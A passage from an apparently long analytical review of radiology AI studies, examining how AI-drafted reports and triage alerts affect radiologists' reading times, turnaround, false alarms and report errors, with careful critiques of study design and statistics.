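Khoobi and colleagues interpret the smaller number of eye movements as more efficient viewing, but it could also mean that readers searched less. They treated the whole X-ray as one area, so we can't tell from their data whether a reader who accepted the AI's "no fluid" had looked at the corners of the lungs, where fluid collects. Trusting the AI was still a good strategy in this experiment, because the AI alone agreed with the experts more closely (0.81) than the readers did with its help.

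### The Northwestern study

Northwestern trained its own model on about 4.2 million past X-ray examinations. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested it in routine care from November 2023 to April 2024. The model drafted reports for X-rays of any part of the body, taking a median of three seconds per draft. Radiologists could insert the draft by choosing a template in their usual reporting software. They had to attest that they had interpreted the images themselves.

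The measured time began when the radiologist first opened the X-ray and included both reading the image and documenting the findings. It excluded the time the X-ray waited in the queue but presumably included any time spent on phone calls.

Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 reports that 22 radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written without them. For each radiologist, they used the last consecutive reports from before the radiologist's first use of a draft, matched in number and in the split between chest and other X-rays. They excluded X-rays for which a trainee had written a preliminary report.

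They then fitted a mixed-effects model with terms for the draft, the type of X-ray and the radiologist. The estimated time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds with a draft. The saving of 29.4 seconds (15.5%) has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could plausibly be between 8 and 51 seconds.

Radiologists in the same sections who did not use drafts went from 184 to 194 seconds over the study, a change that was not statistically significant. A department-wide improvement, such as faster computers, is therefore unlikely to explain the saving. Selection is a more serious concern, because radiologists could choose when to use a draft, whereas the earlier reports were the last consecutive ones before drafts were used. If they preferred drafts for simple X-rays, some of the saving is due to the simpler X-rays rather than the drafts.

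The effect also varied widely among radiologists. According to the supplement by Huang and colleagues, 15 of the 22 radiologists were faster with drafts and seven were slower, with average changes ranging from 192 seconds saved to 63 seconds lost. If drafts made no difference, at least 15 of 22 would be faster by chance about one time in fifteen. All but the first row of this table are simple calculations from the supplement's figures for each radiologist.

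| Summary | Without drafts (s) | With drafts (s) | Saving (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 189.2 | 159.8 | 29.4 |
| Average of the 22 radiologists' averages | 191.2 | 162.7 | 28.5 |
| Same, without the three largest savers | 133.7 | 125.7 | 8.0 |
| Average of all reports | 138.1 | 119.6 | 18.5 |
| Same, without Radiologist 2 | 136.3 | 131.2 | 5.1 |

The published result is very close to the second row, which suggests that the model weighted the radiologists about equally, even though Radiologist 1 used drafts for 3,267 reports and Radiologist 19 for 29. The three radiologists with the largest time savings account for most of the 28.5 seconds but wrote only 215 of the 11,980 reports with drafts.

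Those three also had unusually slow baselines. Radiologist 19's 29 earlier reports took an average of 15 minutes each, which is very long for an X-ray. A single hour-long interruption with a case open would add about two minutes to that average. Some of these savings could therefore be regression to the mean, as with the slow hospitals in the previous section.

Huang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on any one radiologist by refitting the model 22 times, leaving out a different radiologist each time. The time saving remained significant every time and was usually around 30 seconds. Leaving out one radiologist at a time can't show whether the result depends on three of them together.

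For staffing, the average across all reports matters more. By that measure, drafts saved 18.5 seconds per report, or 13%. The total saving was about 61 hours, close to the 63 hours Huang and colleagues give. But about four-fifths of those hours came from Radiologist 2, who saved 59 seconds per report on almost 3,000 reports. Radiologists 1 and 3, who together wrote over 5,000 reports with drafts, saved three seconds and one second per report. Drafts can save a lot of time in routine work, but in this study they did so mainly for one of the three heaviest users. It would be useful to know what Radiologist 2 did differently.

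Drafts that needed less editing didn't save radiologists more time. In the typical chest report, edits amounted to 31% of the draft's word count, compared with 63% for other X-rays, such as limbs and spines. Yet the ten radiologists who used drafts only for non-chest X-rays saved 46 seconds per report, while the six who used them only for chest X-rays, excluding Radiologist 2, saved about one second. Interruptions in the small non-chest samples may account for much of this difference.

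Among reports written from drafts, each edited word was associated with about 1.2 extra seconds, so at that rate 25 more edited words would cancel the published saving. Editing may not account for all of that time, because difficult X-rays need both more edits and more thought. The association still suggests that better drafts would save more time. Northwestern's model was small for its time, and a stronger one might produce drafts that need far fewer corrections.

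AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025) describes a later study by the same group, covering 52,230 CT scans, that again matched radiologists' assisted reports with their own reports from just before. Reporting was faster with drafts, but the design has the same weakness if radiologists chose which drafts to use.

### Smaller experiments with drafts

In an experiment, researchers can avoid the selection problem by deciding in advance which scans come with a draft. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, December 2024) is a pilot study with one qualified radiologist and two residents. Each reader reported 20 chest CT scans, half with a draft and half with a standard template for a normal scan. Different readers had the draft for different scans, and each reader saw each scan only once, so the study needed no washout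 period.

To simulate AI drafts, Acosta and colleagues had GPT-4, a general language model, insert the findings from each scan's original report into a template. For half of the scans, they also had it introduce one to three errors, such as a false finding or the omission of a real one. The software highlighted the abnormal findings in the draft, whether or not they were correct.

The median time from opening a scan to signing the report fell from 573 to 435 seconds, or 24%. One reader supplied most of the saving:

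- Reader 1's median fell from 678 to 356 seconds.
- Reader 2's fell from 354 to 312 seconds.
- Reader 3's fell from 904 to 879 seconds, but the mean rose from 947 to 1,015.

Whether Reader 3 slowed down therefore depends on the summary statistic. Each condition had ten scans, so a single difficult scan could have raised the mean.

The pilot probably overstates the benefits of drafting, because the drafts without planted errors were based on a radiologist's own report of the same scan, an advantage that a model writing from the images alone doesn't have. The planted errors in the other drafts partly offset this. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in the final reports that started from a draft and 0.38 in the others, or about eight errors in 30 reports and eleven in 29. These numbers are too small to show that drafts are safe. Acosta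 and colleagues don't report how many of the planted errors remained in the signed reports, which would have been the most interesting result.

All three readers said working from drafts took less mental effort, but they rated their likelihood of recommending the system to colleagues at 5, 9 and 10 out of 10. Four of the researchers, including two of the paper's lead authors, worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a drafting-software company that one of them co-founded.

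A Chinese trial, *From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested real AI drafts with real patients. Two junior radiologists reported each chest X-ray separately, one of them starting from an AI draft, and a senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports. The juniors' average writing time was 146.6 seconds without AI and 119.4 with it, or 18.5% less. Different people worked with and without the AI, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups. Bai and colleagues expect better drafts to speed up the senior's review too, but the trial timed only the juniors.

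Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, tested a model for drafting CT reports, developed by researchers at several universities and Alibaba. Six junior and mid-level radiologists at a hospital that had not supplied training data drafted chest CT reports 29.6% faster with it. For abdominal CT, Wang and colleagues emphasise completeness, which senior radiologists rated 11.3% higher with the model. As with the nodule software in Seoul, AI drafts can save time on scans of one part of the body and make reports more thorough for another.

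### Are radiologists learning, or looking less?

Radiologists can get faster as they gain experience with AI drafts. *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, by Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham and colleagues, followed five radiologists through 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches. Every X-ray came with a draft from KARA-CXR, a research model from the Korean company Kakao. Over the study, the average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts the radiologists approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

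Both times come from readings with AI, so the 6.5-second drop shows how reading times changed as the radiologists got used to the drafts, not how long the readings would have taken without AI. Applied Radiology's news article *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) blurs this distinction by saying that the AI reports cut interpretation times by about a quarter.

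As with the nodule software, the change could reflect greater skill or less checking. Skill here would include knowing where the software tends to make mistakes and no longer rewriting correct sentences just to change the wording.

The rise in approvals explains little of the 6.5 seconds saved per X-ray. Approvals rose by 5.6 per hundred drafts, so even if approving a draft took no time and editing one took the full 25.8 seconds, the extra approvals would have saved only about 1.4 seconds per X-ray. Most of the saving must have come from faster checking, faster editing or easier X-rays in the later batches.

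According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, Hong's team writes that growing comfort with approving drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy" of the final reports. The team also doubts whether the gains are large enough to matter clinically. The radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones, so they did not approve drafts indiscriminately. But these rates cover the whole experiment and don't show whether scrutiny declined over the course of it.

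Researchers could test whether radiologists are learning or looking less by putting a few wrong statements into every batch of drafts. Radiologists who are learning should catch at least as many of these errors at the end as at the beginning, while those who are looking less would catch fewer. Eye tracking could also help if it recorded which parts of the X-ray the reader inspected before approving the draft.

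In an earlier experiment by the same team, the average reading time fell from 34.2 seconds without KARA-CXR's drafts to 19.8 seconds with them, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. One of the five readers, who remained sceptical of the drafts throughout, took longer with them. That reader may have been doing the checking that a draft requires under the accounting rule. The team included researchers from Kakao and another Seoul company, Soombit.ai, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*.

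Sridharan and colleagues report that the radiologists in the Singapore study struck out AI findings in nearly half of the cases but added a finding the AI had not flagged in only 3.1%. The software may have found nearly everything while also raising many false alarms, or it may be easier to strike out a wrong statement than to notice a missing one. Sridharan and colleagues did not check the reports against later scans or biopsies, so either is possible.

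The time saved in Singapore was also largest for the X-rays with the least to check. The median time fell from two minutes to 12 seconds for X-rays that the AI classed as normal, and from two minutes to about 69 seconds for those with three or more findings. Radiologists in the hospital study from the first section were slightly faster than 12 seconds when the AI found nothing, so that isn't an alarming time for a normal chest X-ray. The two-minute baseline is less certain, because the unaided times seem to have been recorded in whole minutes.

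### Errors in drafts and in signed reports

An error in a draft need not harm anyone if the radiologist corrects it, so the quality of drafts is distinct from the quality of signed reports.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a 2025 study, led by Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital, in which seven chest radiologists judged KARA-CXR's unedited reports. They found 88.4% acceptable, about the same as the 89.2% for reports by radiologists, according to ReachMD. The readers in Hong's batches, who used the same company's model, applied a stricter standard and approved only 55 to 60% of drafts without changes. Radiologists evidently edit many drafts that a reviewer would find acceptable, which limits how much time those drafts can save.

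At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues tested a program that searched the drafts for unexpected collapsed lungs, which can quickly become dangerous. It ran in the background without alerting anyone. Radiologists reported 33 cases that met the program's criteria and that they had called in to the patients' doctors, and the program flagged 24 of them. In the other nine, the draft reported no significant collapse, although the radiologists had described eight of these cases as small, suspected or uncertain. Of the program's 78 flags, 22 were not collapsed lungs.

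Huang and colleagues found that radiologists corrected 16 of the 11,980 earlier reports with an addendum, a note added after signing, and 17 of the 11,980 written from drafts. This is weak evidence about error rates, because radiologists can only correct errors that someone notices.

The second measure was a peer review of 800 reports, half of them written from AI drafts. Each reviewer interpreted the X-ray independently, then rated the report's clinical accuracy on a four-point scale and its wording on a three-point scale. Reviewers did not know who had written a report or whether AI had helped, and they never rated their own. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. For chest X-rays, reviewers rated the wording better in reports written from drafts.

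Reviewers agreed unanimously on accuracy for only 61.4% of reports, which makes small differences hard to detect. With 400 reports in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest rise or fall in serious errors.

In the Chinese trial, experts scored the assisted reports slightly higher, at 4.37 against 4.11. The journal version, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, gives nearly the same scores (4.36 and 4.12). The rate of pneumonia diagnoses is harder to interpret. It was 55.2% with AI and 36.4% without it, although both groups reported the same patients' X-rays. Bai and colleagues think that the AI gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one. This helps patients if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, the draft has made an uncertain radiologist sound sure, and a reviewer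 may well still rate the report higher because it is clearer.

The largest claim for better quality comes from Aidoc, a company that sells radiology AI. On 30 November 2026, it announced results for First Read, its software for drafting reports on CT scans and chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had used First Read, and rated each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER, a standard American peer-review system.

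| | Without First Read | With First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT reports with a clinically important discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray reports with one | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |

In absolute terms, that is 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. These differences are far too large to be due to chance if the two groups were of similar size and otherwise alike. They are also consistent with Northwestern's finding of no difference. At First Read's rates for chest X-rays, 400 reports would contain about 19 important discrepancies without drafts and 13 with them, a difference that probably wouldn't have shown up in Northwestern's review.

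The figures come from an announcement by Aidoc, which has an interest in the result and describes the study as preliminary. Blinding the reviewers prevents them from favouring the AI, unless they can recognise a drafted report by its style, but it doesn't make the two groups of reports comparable. If more careful radiologists chose to use First Read, or if radiologists used it for simpler scans, discrepancies would be rarer with it even if the drafts had no effect. Reviewers who see a report alongside the images may also be inclined to agree with it, which would hide errors in both groups.

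The announcement's discrepancy figures also don't measure speed. A radiologist who finds more because a draft lists more might take longer, which would be a reasonable trade. A useful trial of First Read would randomly assign scans to be reported with or without an AI draft, and publish both reporting times and discrepancy rates.

First Read is still investigational. In June 2026, the FDA gave it a Breakthrough Device Designation for chest X-rays, which speeds up the review of promising devices but does not clear them for sale. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that the tool is meant to draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. Each extra finding in a draft could save the radiologist some dictation, but the radiologist also has to check it.

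## Alerts for lung clots and brain bleeds

Triage software is meant to change the order in which radiologists read scans, not how they read them. Hospitals usually judge it by turnaround time. In *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents*, Mansuri, Li and colleagues (2025) note that little data exists on how long radiologists take to interpret the scans.

### Moving one scan to the front

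Suppose ten scans are waiting when a radiologist starts work. Each takes six minutes to read, and one, at a random place in the list, shows a clot. The first scan waits 0 minutes, the second 6 and the tenth 54, so the scan with the clot waits 27 minutes on average.

| | Arrival order | Clot moved to the front |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the scan with the clot | 27 min | 0 min |
| Average wait for the other nine | 27 min | 30 min |
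| Average wait for all ten | 27 min | 27 min |
| Radiologist's total reading time | 60 min | 60 min |

The patient with the clot waits 27 minutes less, and the other nine each wait three minutes longer. This is worthwhile because half an hour can matter a lot to someone with a clot and three minutes rarely matter to someone without one, but it saves the radiologist no time.

Mistakes by the software reduce the gain. If it also flags two healthy scans, the scan with the clot shares the front of the list with them, and the patient waits six minutes on average. If it misses the clot and flags a healthy scan instead, the patient waits 30 minutes, longer than with no software.

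Real worklists keep filling up while the radiologist reads. In an FDA paper, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) modelled this with queueing theory. In their main example, one radiologist takes ten minutes per scan on average, 10% of patients have the disease, and the software flags 95% of diseased scans and 11% of healthy ones. The benefit depends mostly on the load, the share of time the radiologist is busy.

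They report that triage saves a diseased patient about two minutes at a load of 30% and about an hour at 80%. The second figure looks too high, because the average wait without AI at that load is only 40 minutes. The standard formulas for the simplest version of their model give these waits:

| Average wait (minutes) | Load of 30% | Load of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Any scan, without AI | 4.3 | 40 |
| Flagged scans | 0.6 | 1.8 |
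| Unflagged scans | 5.2 | 49 |
| All scans, with AI | 4.3 | 40 |
| Diseased scans, with AI | 0.8 | 4.2 |

Triage therefore saves a diseased patient about three minutes in the quiet clinic and 36 in the busy one. It still helps most where radiologists are busy, but the 5% of diseased patients whom the software misses still wait nine minutes longer in the busy clinic than they would without it.

The model assumes that AI doesn't change reading times. It also assumes that a radiologist stops reading the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives and later resumes it without losing any time. Many radiologists would finish the current scan first, which makes the saving smaller. Those who switch probably have to reread part of the first scan when they return to it.

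### A lung-clot tool in Chicago

Doctors look for a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, with a CT scan after injecting a dye that makes the blood vessels show up. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 of these scans, taken at one academic hospital before and after it adopted Aidoc's triage software. The researchers work at the FDA and the University of Chicago, and Aidoc was not involved.

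They measured turnaround time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report, and only for scans that showed a clot.

| | Before AI (min) | With AI (min) | Saving (min, 95% interval) | Model's prediction (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours, mean | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Working hours, median | 35.4 | 22.4 | 13.0 | |
| Off-hours, mean | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |
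| Off-hours, median | 24.7 | 26.0 | −1.3 | |

The mean time saved during working hours was larger than the median partly because the software shortened the longest waits. Before AI, one positive scan in forty waited more than seven hours. Afterwards, one in forty waited more than about three hours and twenty minutes.

Thompson and colleagues used a queueing model to explain the difference between day and night. Their data were 527,234 records from the hospital's PACS, covering every type of scan read by the radiologists who also read the lung-clot scans. A new scan arrived every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes off-hours. Three radiologists taking just over six minutes per scan on average would be busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% off-hours. The software therefore has a long queue to reorder in working hours and almost none off-hours.

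The match between the predicted and observed savings is weaker support for the model than it seems, because the predictions depend on how many radiologists were available, which the logs don't show. The department told the researchers that it was usually three or four, and the predictions in the table assume three. With four during the day, the predicted saving falls to almost zero, and with two off-hours it rises to nearly an hour. The observed savings also have wide intervals, so quite different predictions would have matched them too.

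The reading times are also rough estimates. The PACS recorded when a radiologist closed a case but not when they opened it, so Thompson and colleagues used the time between one closing and the next. They did this only for residents (doctors in training) and excluded gaps of over an hour and days with fewer than 30 cases. The remaining gaps can still include phone calls or time with no cases to read. All the reading times come from before the AI was introduced, so the study can't show whether alerts made the reading itself faster or slower.

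The observed savings are also hard to interpret. Thompson and colleagues excluded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the technologist had typed in an end time later than the report. This presumably removed many of the quickest reports, so if the AI made more reports very quick, the exclusion hid part of the saving. If the two periods ran back to back, the AI period began around December 2019 and was almost entirely during the pandemic. Turnaround times for other scans would have been a useful comparison, but Thompson and colleagues report them only for positive scans.

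The difference between the day and night savings, about 19 minutes with a standard error of roughly 11, is not firmly established either, and chance could plausibly explain it. The queue model is still a good reason to believe the difference is real.

Moving flagged scans up the shared worklist probably delayed other patients' scans by well under a minute on average, because only about one scan in 200 would have been flagged.

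### Long queues and short ones

Thompson and colleagues list earlier studies of lung-clot software that seem to contradict each other. Schmuelling and colleagues found a saving of seven minutes that was not statistically significant, while Topff and colleagues saw the median turnaround fall from 7,772 minutes (over five days) to 148 (two and a half hours). Topff's team studied clots found by chance on scans ordered for other reasons. Such scans are not read urgently, which leaves a long wait for the software to shorten. But Savage and colleagues also studied chance findings and saw no significant change, so these scans may not always face a long queue.

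Studies of software for bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage) show a similar pattern. In *Advanced machine learning in action*, from 2018, routine head scans that the AI had moved up waited a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 for other routine scans. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, from 2021, reports shorter delays for flagged outpatient and inpatient scans but no significant change for emergency scans, which are usually near the front already. Kim, Jang and Oh's Korean study of 956 brain scans found that radiologists read bleeds earlier in the day's order after the software was introduced.

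The largest study to find no time saving covered 9,954 head scans, about a fifth of which showed a bleed. Average turnaround for scans with a bleed was 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 with it, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. These waits were long enough to shorten, so an emergency queue can't fully explain the lack of a saving.

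*Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for a French teleradiology network, whose radiologists read scans remotely for several hospitals. The researchers compared 283 patients from June 2020 with 289 from June 2021, after the network introduced triage software from Avicenna.AI. Mean turnaround fell by 26.6 minutes. Several of the researchers work for Avicenna.AI.

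The fall is for all patients, only 12% of whom had a bleed. Reordering a list can't shorten the average wait of everyone on it, as the ten-scan example shows. Head scans may have been read ahead of other kinds of scan that weren't included in the study. Otherwise, the radiologists must have become faster, or the network must have had more staff or less work in June 2021 than a year earlier. For patients with a bleed, the wait before a radiologist assessed the scan fell by 31 minutes, but this was not statistically significant.

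### A chest X-ray worklist in Singapore

The same test is useful for the Singapore chest X-ray study described earlier, in which Sridharan and colleagues combined a triaged worklist with AI-drafted reports. They counted "turnaround time" from the start of the radiologist's session, and the mean fell from 876 minutes to 82.

The software sorted 1,054 X-rays into four levels, from normal to critical (a collapsed lung, for example). Without AI, the eight radiologists read the X-rays in order of arrival, and turnaround did not differ significantly between levels. With AI, the median turnaround was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 for normal ones. This 45-minute gap is the best evidence that the triage worked, although only 28 X-rays were critical.

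Triage can't explain the 13-hour fall in the mean, because reordering X-rays doesn't change the mean when they all take about the same time to read. Faster reporting explains only some of it. Eight radiologists sharing 1,054 X-rays would read about 132 each. Even at four minutes per X-ray, which is slow for this study, each radiologist would finish in under nine hours, and the mean time to finish an X-ray would be about four and a half hours. The recorded mean was more than 14 hours.

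The clock must therefore have run while the radiologists were not reading these X-rays. In the session without AI, they worked on a live list, so the clock may even have started before some patients were X-rayed, whereas in the AI session the whole set was already stored in the system. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of triage from that of the drafted reports. The fall in time per report is more trustworthy than the fall in turnaround.

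### Alerts that arrive after the scan is open

Triage can only work if the alert arrives before the radiologist opens the scan. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that alerts rarely arrived in time at a large American health system. They tracked 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots, signed by 389 radiologists. Eight sites adopted the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

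When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a preview image. The median radiologist had already opened 99.7% of cases by the time the alert appeared. In the few cases where the alert came first, it typically appeared about nine minutes before the radiologist opened the scan.

Other times in the log suggest that the alerts came late. The median radiologist signed the report about 15 minutes after starting the draft, which usually happened as soon as the scan was open, but only nine minutes after the alert. So a typical alert probably arrived about five minutes into the reading, too late to shorten the patient's wait. At best it gave the radiologist a second opinion.

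The 99.7% may be somewhat too high, because Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues counted only alerts whose recipient also signed the report, and a radiologist who has already opened a scan is especially likely to sign its report. But even if the true figure were much lower, triage could make little difference.

The radiologists moved the cursor over the preview image in about a third of the alerts. They finished those reports sooner, by a mean of 25.7 minutes per radiologist but a median of only 1.4 minutes. A few reports that stayed open for hours probably raised the mean. The log records each of these interactions as lasting exactly one minute, so it can't show how long anyone looked at the AI's output.

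### Order-to-diagnosis time is not reading time

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also measured the time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis.

| Hours from order to diagnosis | Before AI | With AI | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 3.57 | 3.72 | +0.15 (0.07) |
| Radiologist found a clot | 3.23 | 3.61 | +0.39 (0.19) |
| Radiologist found no clot | 3.61 | 3.72 | +0.11 (0.08) |

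The researchers describe the overall time as stable at about 3.6 hours while the number of scans rose by 16%, and they call this time "per-scan reading time". They attribute the longer time for positive scans to a longer review of what the AI had flagged.

This interpretation is hard to accept, because the interval includes much more than reading. After the order, staff have to bring the patient to the scanner, insert a line for the dye and acquire the images, and then the scan may wait for a radiologist. According to the log, radiologists took about 20 minutes on average from opening a scan to signing the report, or about 9% of the 3.7-hour interval. Doubling their speed would have shortened the interval by only ten minutes, and a slightly longer wait for the scanner would have hidden that.

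The supposed extra review for positive scans is 0.39 hours, or 23 minutes. With AI, the median radiologist signed a flagged report 17 or 18 minutes after the alert, so the extra review would be longer than the entire time from alert to signature. The average times after an alert are longer, at 30 to 52 minutes, but radiologists probably weren't studying the images throughout.

If radiologists spend longer reviewing flagged scans, those scans should also take longer than the others. In the AI period, scans took 3.61 hours when the radiologist and the AI both found a clot, 3.74 when neither did, and 3.99 when the radiologist rejected the AI's flag. The longer time for rejected flags could reflect extra checking, but it was only about a quarter of an hour more than when neither found a clot, and patients with rejected flags may have been more complicated.

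Other changes could easily explain a rise of 23 minutes. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, and the earlier period began in 2012, so it covers years of changes in equipment and staffing. A few very long cases can also move these averages a lot, because the standard deviation is about ten hours. The change for positive scans is only about twice its standard error.

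The 16% rise in scan volume compares more than seven years without AI at the largest sites with about five years with it, so the number of scans per month grew by much more than 16%. Keeping the interval roughly stable during such growth is an achievement, but the hospitals may have managed it with more scanners or staff. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also report that the number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. Ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work, so the rise may only mean, as they mention, that fewer radiologists shared this type of scan.

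The staggered rollout would allow a better test. For about a year, the three largest sites had the software and most of the others did not, so researchers could compare the change at the two groups in a difference-in-differences study. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate causal effects in later work. To estimate the effect on reading time, they would also need to know when radiologists opened and signed scans before the AI arrived.

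### False alarms in a teleradiology service

Late alerts are a nuisance, and false ones waste time. In the lung-clot study, radiologists confirmed about 84% of the flags. A brain-bleed detector did much worse in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' teleradiology service. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program (2024)* covers 61,704 head scans from after the service introduced the software, and only 21.1% of the flags were correct.

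The main reason is that bleeds were rare, at 2.7% of scans. Out of 1,000 scans, 27 would show a bleed, and the software would flag about 20 of them. It would also wrongly flag 7.9% of the 973 scans without a bleed, or 77. A radiologist who read 40 of these scans in a shift would see about three false flags and often no correct ones.

| Scan | Average reading time |
|---|---|
| No bleed, before AI | 8 min 25 s |
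| No bleed, AI raised no flag | 8 min 38 s |
| No bleed, AI raised a false flag | 9 min 40 s |
| Bleed that the AI flagged | 13 min 34 s |
| Bleed that the AI missed | 14 min 23 s |

By the accounting rule from the first section, the software would have added about 60 hours to the service's workload over 14 months, or roughly four seconds per scan. A falsely flagged scan took 62 seconds longer than an unflagged healthy one, which adds up to about 77 hours across 4,464 scans. A flagged bleed took 49 seconds less than a missed one, which saves about 16 hours across 1,192 scans.

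Both differences may exaggerate the effect of the flags. *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, a summary of the data by Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024), lists image artefacts, calcium deposits and the after-effects of surgery among the causes of false flags. Scans with these features probably take longer to read even without AI, and the bleeds that the software missed were presumably also harder to see. The software returned an error instead of a result for another 5.5% of scans.

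### What the radiologists said

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, June 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists, including 23 neuroradiologists, who had used the same product. They anonymously rated 15 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed or strongly agreed |
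|---|---|
| The AI identifies most bleeds | 32.3% |
| False flags are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| It rarely misses important bleeds | 43.1% |
| I trust it when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust it when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| It has reduced my reading time per scan | 10.8% |
| The extra time on false flags outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| I look less thoroughly when it finds nothing | 6.2% |
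| It makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| Frequent false flags make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| It has improved the quality of care | 20.0% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override it | 32.3% |
| It fits smoothly into the PACS or reporting workflow | 49.2% |
| I recommend that the practice keep using it | 29.2% |
| I would like more feedback or training | 20.0% |

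The researchers wrote the statements themselves, from experience with the software, and did not formally validate them. Unlike the workload questionnaires described earlier, the survey has no question about feeling rushed. It also has no statement that reading as a whole took longer. The published percentages combine "neutral" with disagreement, so the 10.8% doesn't mean that the other 89% saw no time saving. Del Gaizo and colleagues give no response rate, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

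The main outcome, chosen in advance, was agreement with the statement about time lost to false flags. A larger share of neuroradiologists agreed (52.2%, compared with 23.8% of the others), perhaps because they need less help to find a bleed. The difference has a p-value of 0.03 but is based on only 22 people who agreed.

The radiologists' answers may reflect general irritation as well as specific experience. Only a third agreed that the software identifies most bleeds, yet it flagged 75.6% of them in the timing study. If false alarms made the radiologists underrate its ability to find bleeds, the alarms may also have affected their answers about time. Still, the timing data support the majority who did not report a time saving, since reading times for healthy scans rose after the software arrived, whether or not it flagged them.

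False flags came up in 22 of the optional comments, and 13 expressed a low opinion of the tool, with some asking to remove it. Seven complained that results came late or not at all. A late result can add work that a missing one would not, because a radiologist who has already dictated the report may have to reopen the scan to check a flag that is usually false. Five comments raised legal worries, and one radiologist wrote that the software "could potentially 'frame' me" because its output may appear after the report is signed.

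Three comments described extra consultations or second-guessing. A consultation also takes up the time of a colleague, who has to put down another scan, and timing only the flagged scan would leave out the colleague's time. Four respondents praised the tool, and three suggested using it to prioritise or assign scans, which could shorten the wait for patients with a bleed.

Four of the 65 radiologists admitted to looking less thoroughly when the AI found nothing, and none of the four was a neuroradiologist. Others may not have wanted to admit this, so the true number may be higher. Reading times showed no sign of it, since scans the AI didn't flag took 13 seconds longer on average than healthy scans had before the AI was introduced. But the timing study used the radiologists' own reports to identify bleeds, so it would have counted a scan as healthy if both the radiologist and the AI missed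 a bleed.

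## Mammography and brain MRI: faster readings and missed findings

When an AI finds nothing on a scan, the radiologist may finish sooner because the decision is easier or because they searched less. Reading time alone doesn't show which happened, and a shorter search can miss a cancer. Most studies of reading time do not count what the radiologists missed. Breast screening has the best evidence because researchers can follow women for years after a normal result.

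### Speed and errors without AI

Radiologists were debating speed and errors long before AI. In a small experiment published in 2015, five radiologists reported 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at normal speed and 60 at a faster speed. They made 6 major misses at normal speed and 16 at the faster speed.

Studies of reading speed and errors in ordinary work, where radiologists mostly set their own pace, have conflicting results. In an analysis of 254 errors by neuroradiologists, fast reading was associated more with overlooking a finding than with misjudging one. But in a comparison described in Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*, scans with errors took longer to interpret than scans without errors (16.3 minutes versus 14.8). In AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, CT scans with errors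 took 25.8 minutes to report and the others took 25.0. That study included only 27 scans, and the times varied by 15 minutes or more, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few minutes.

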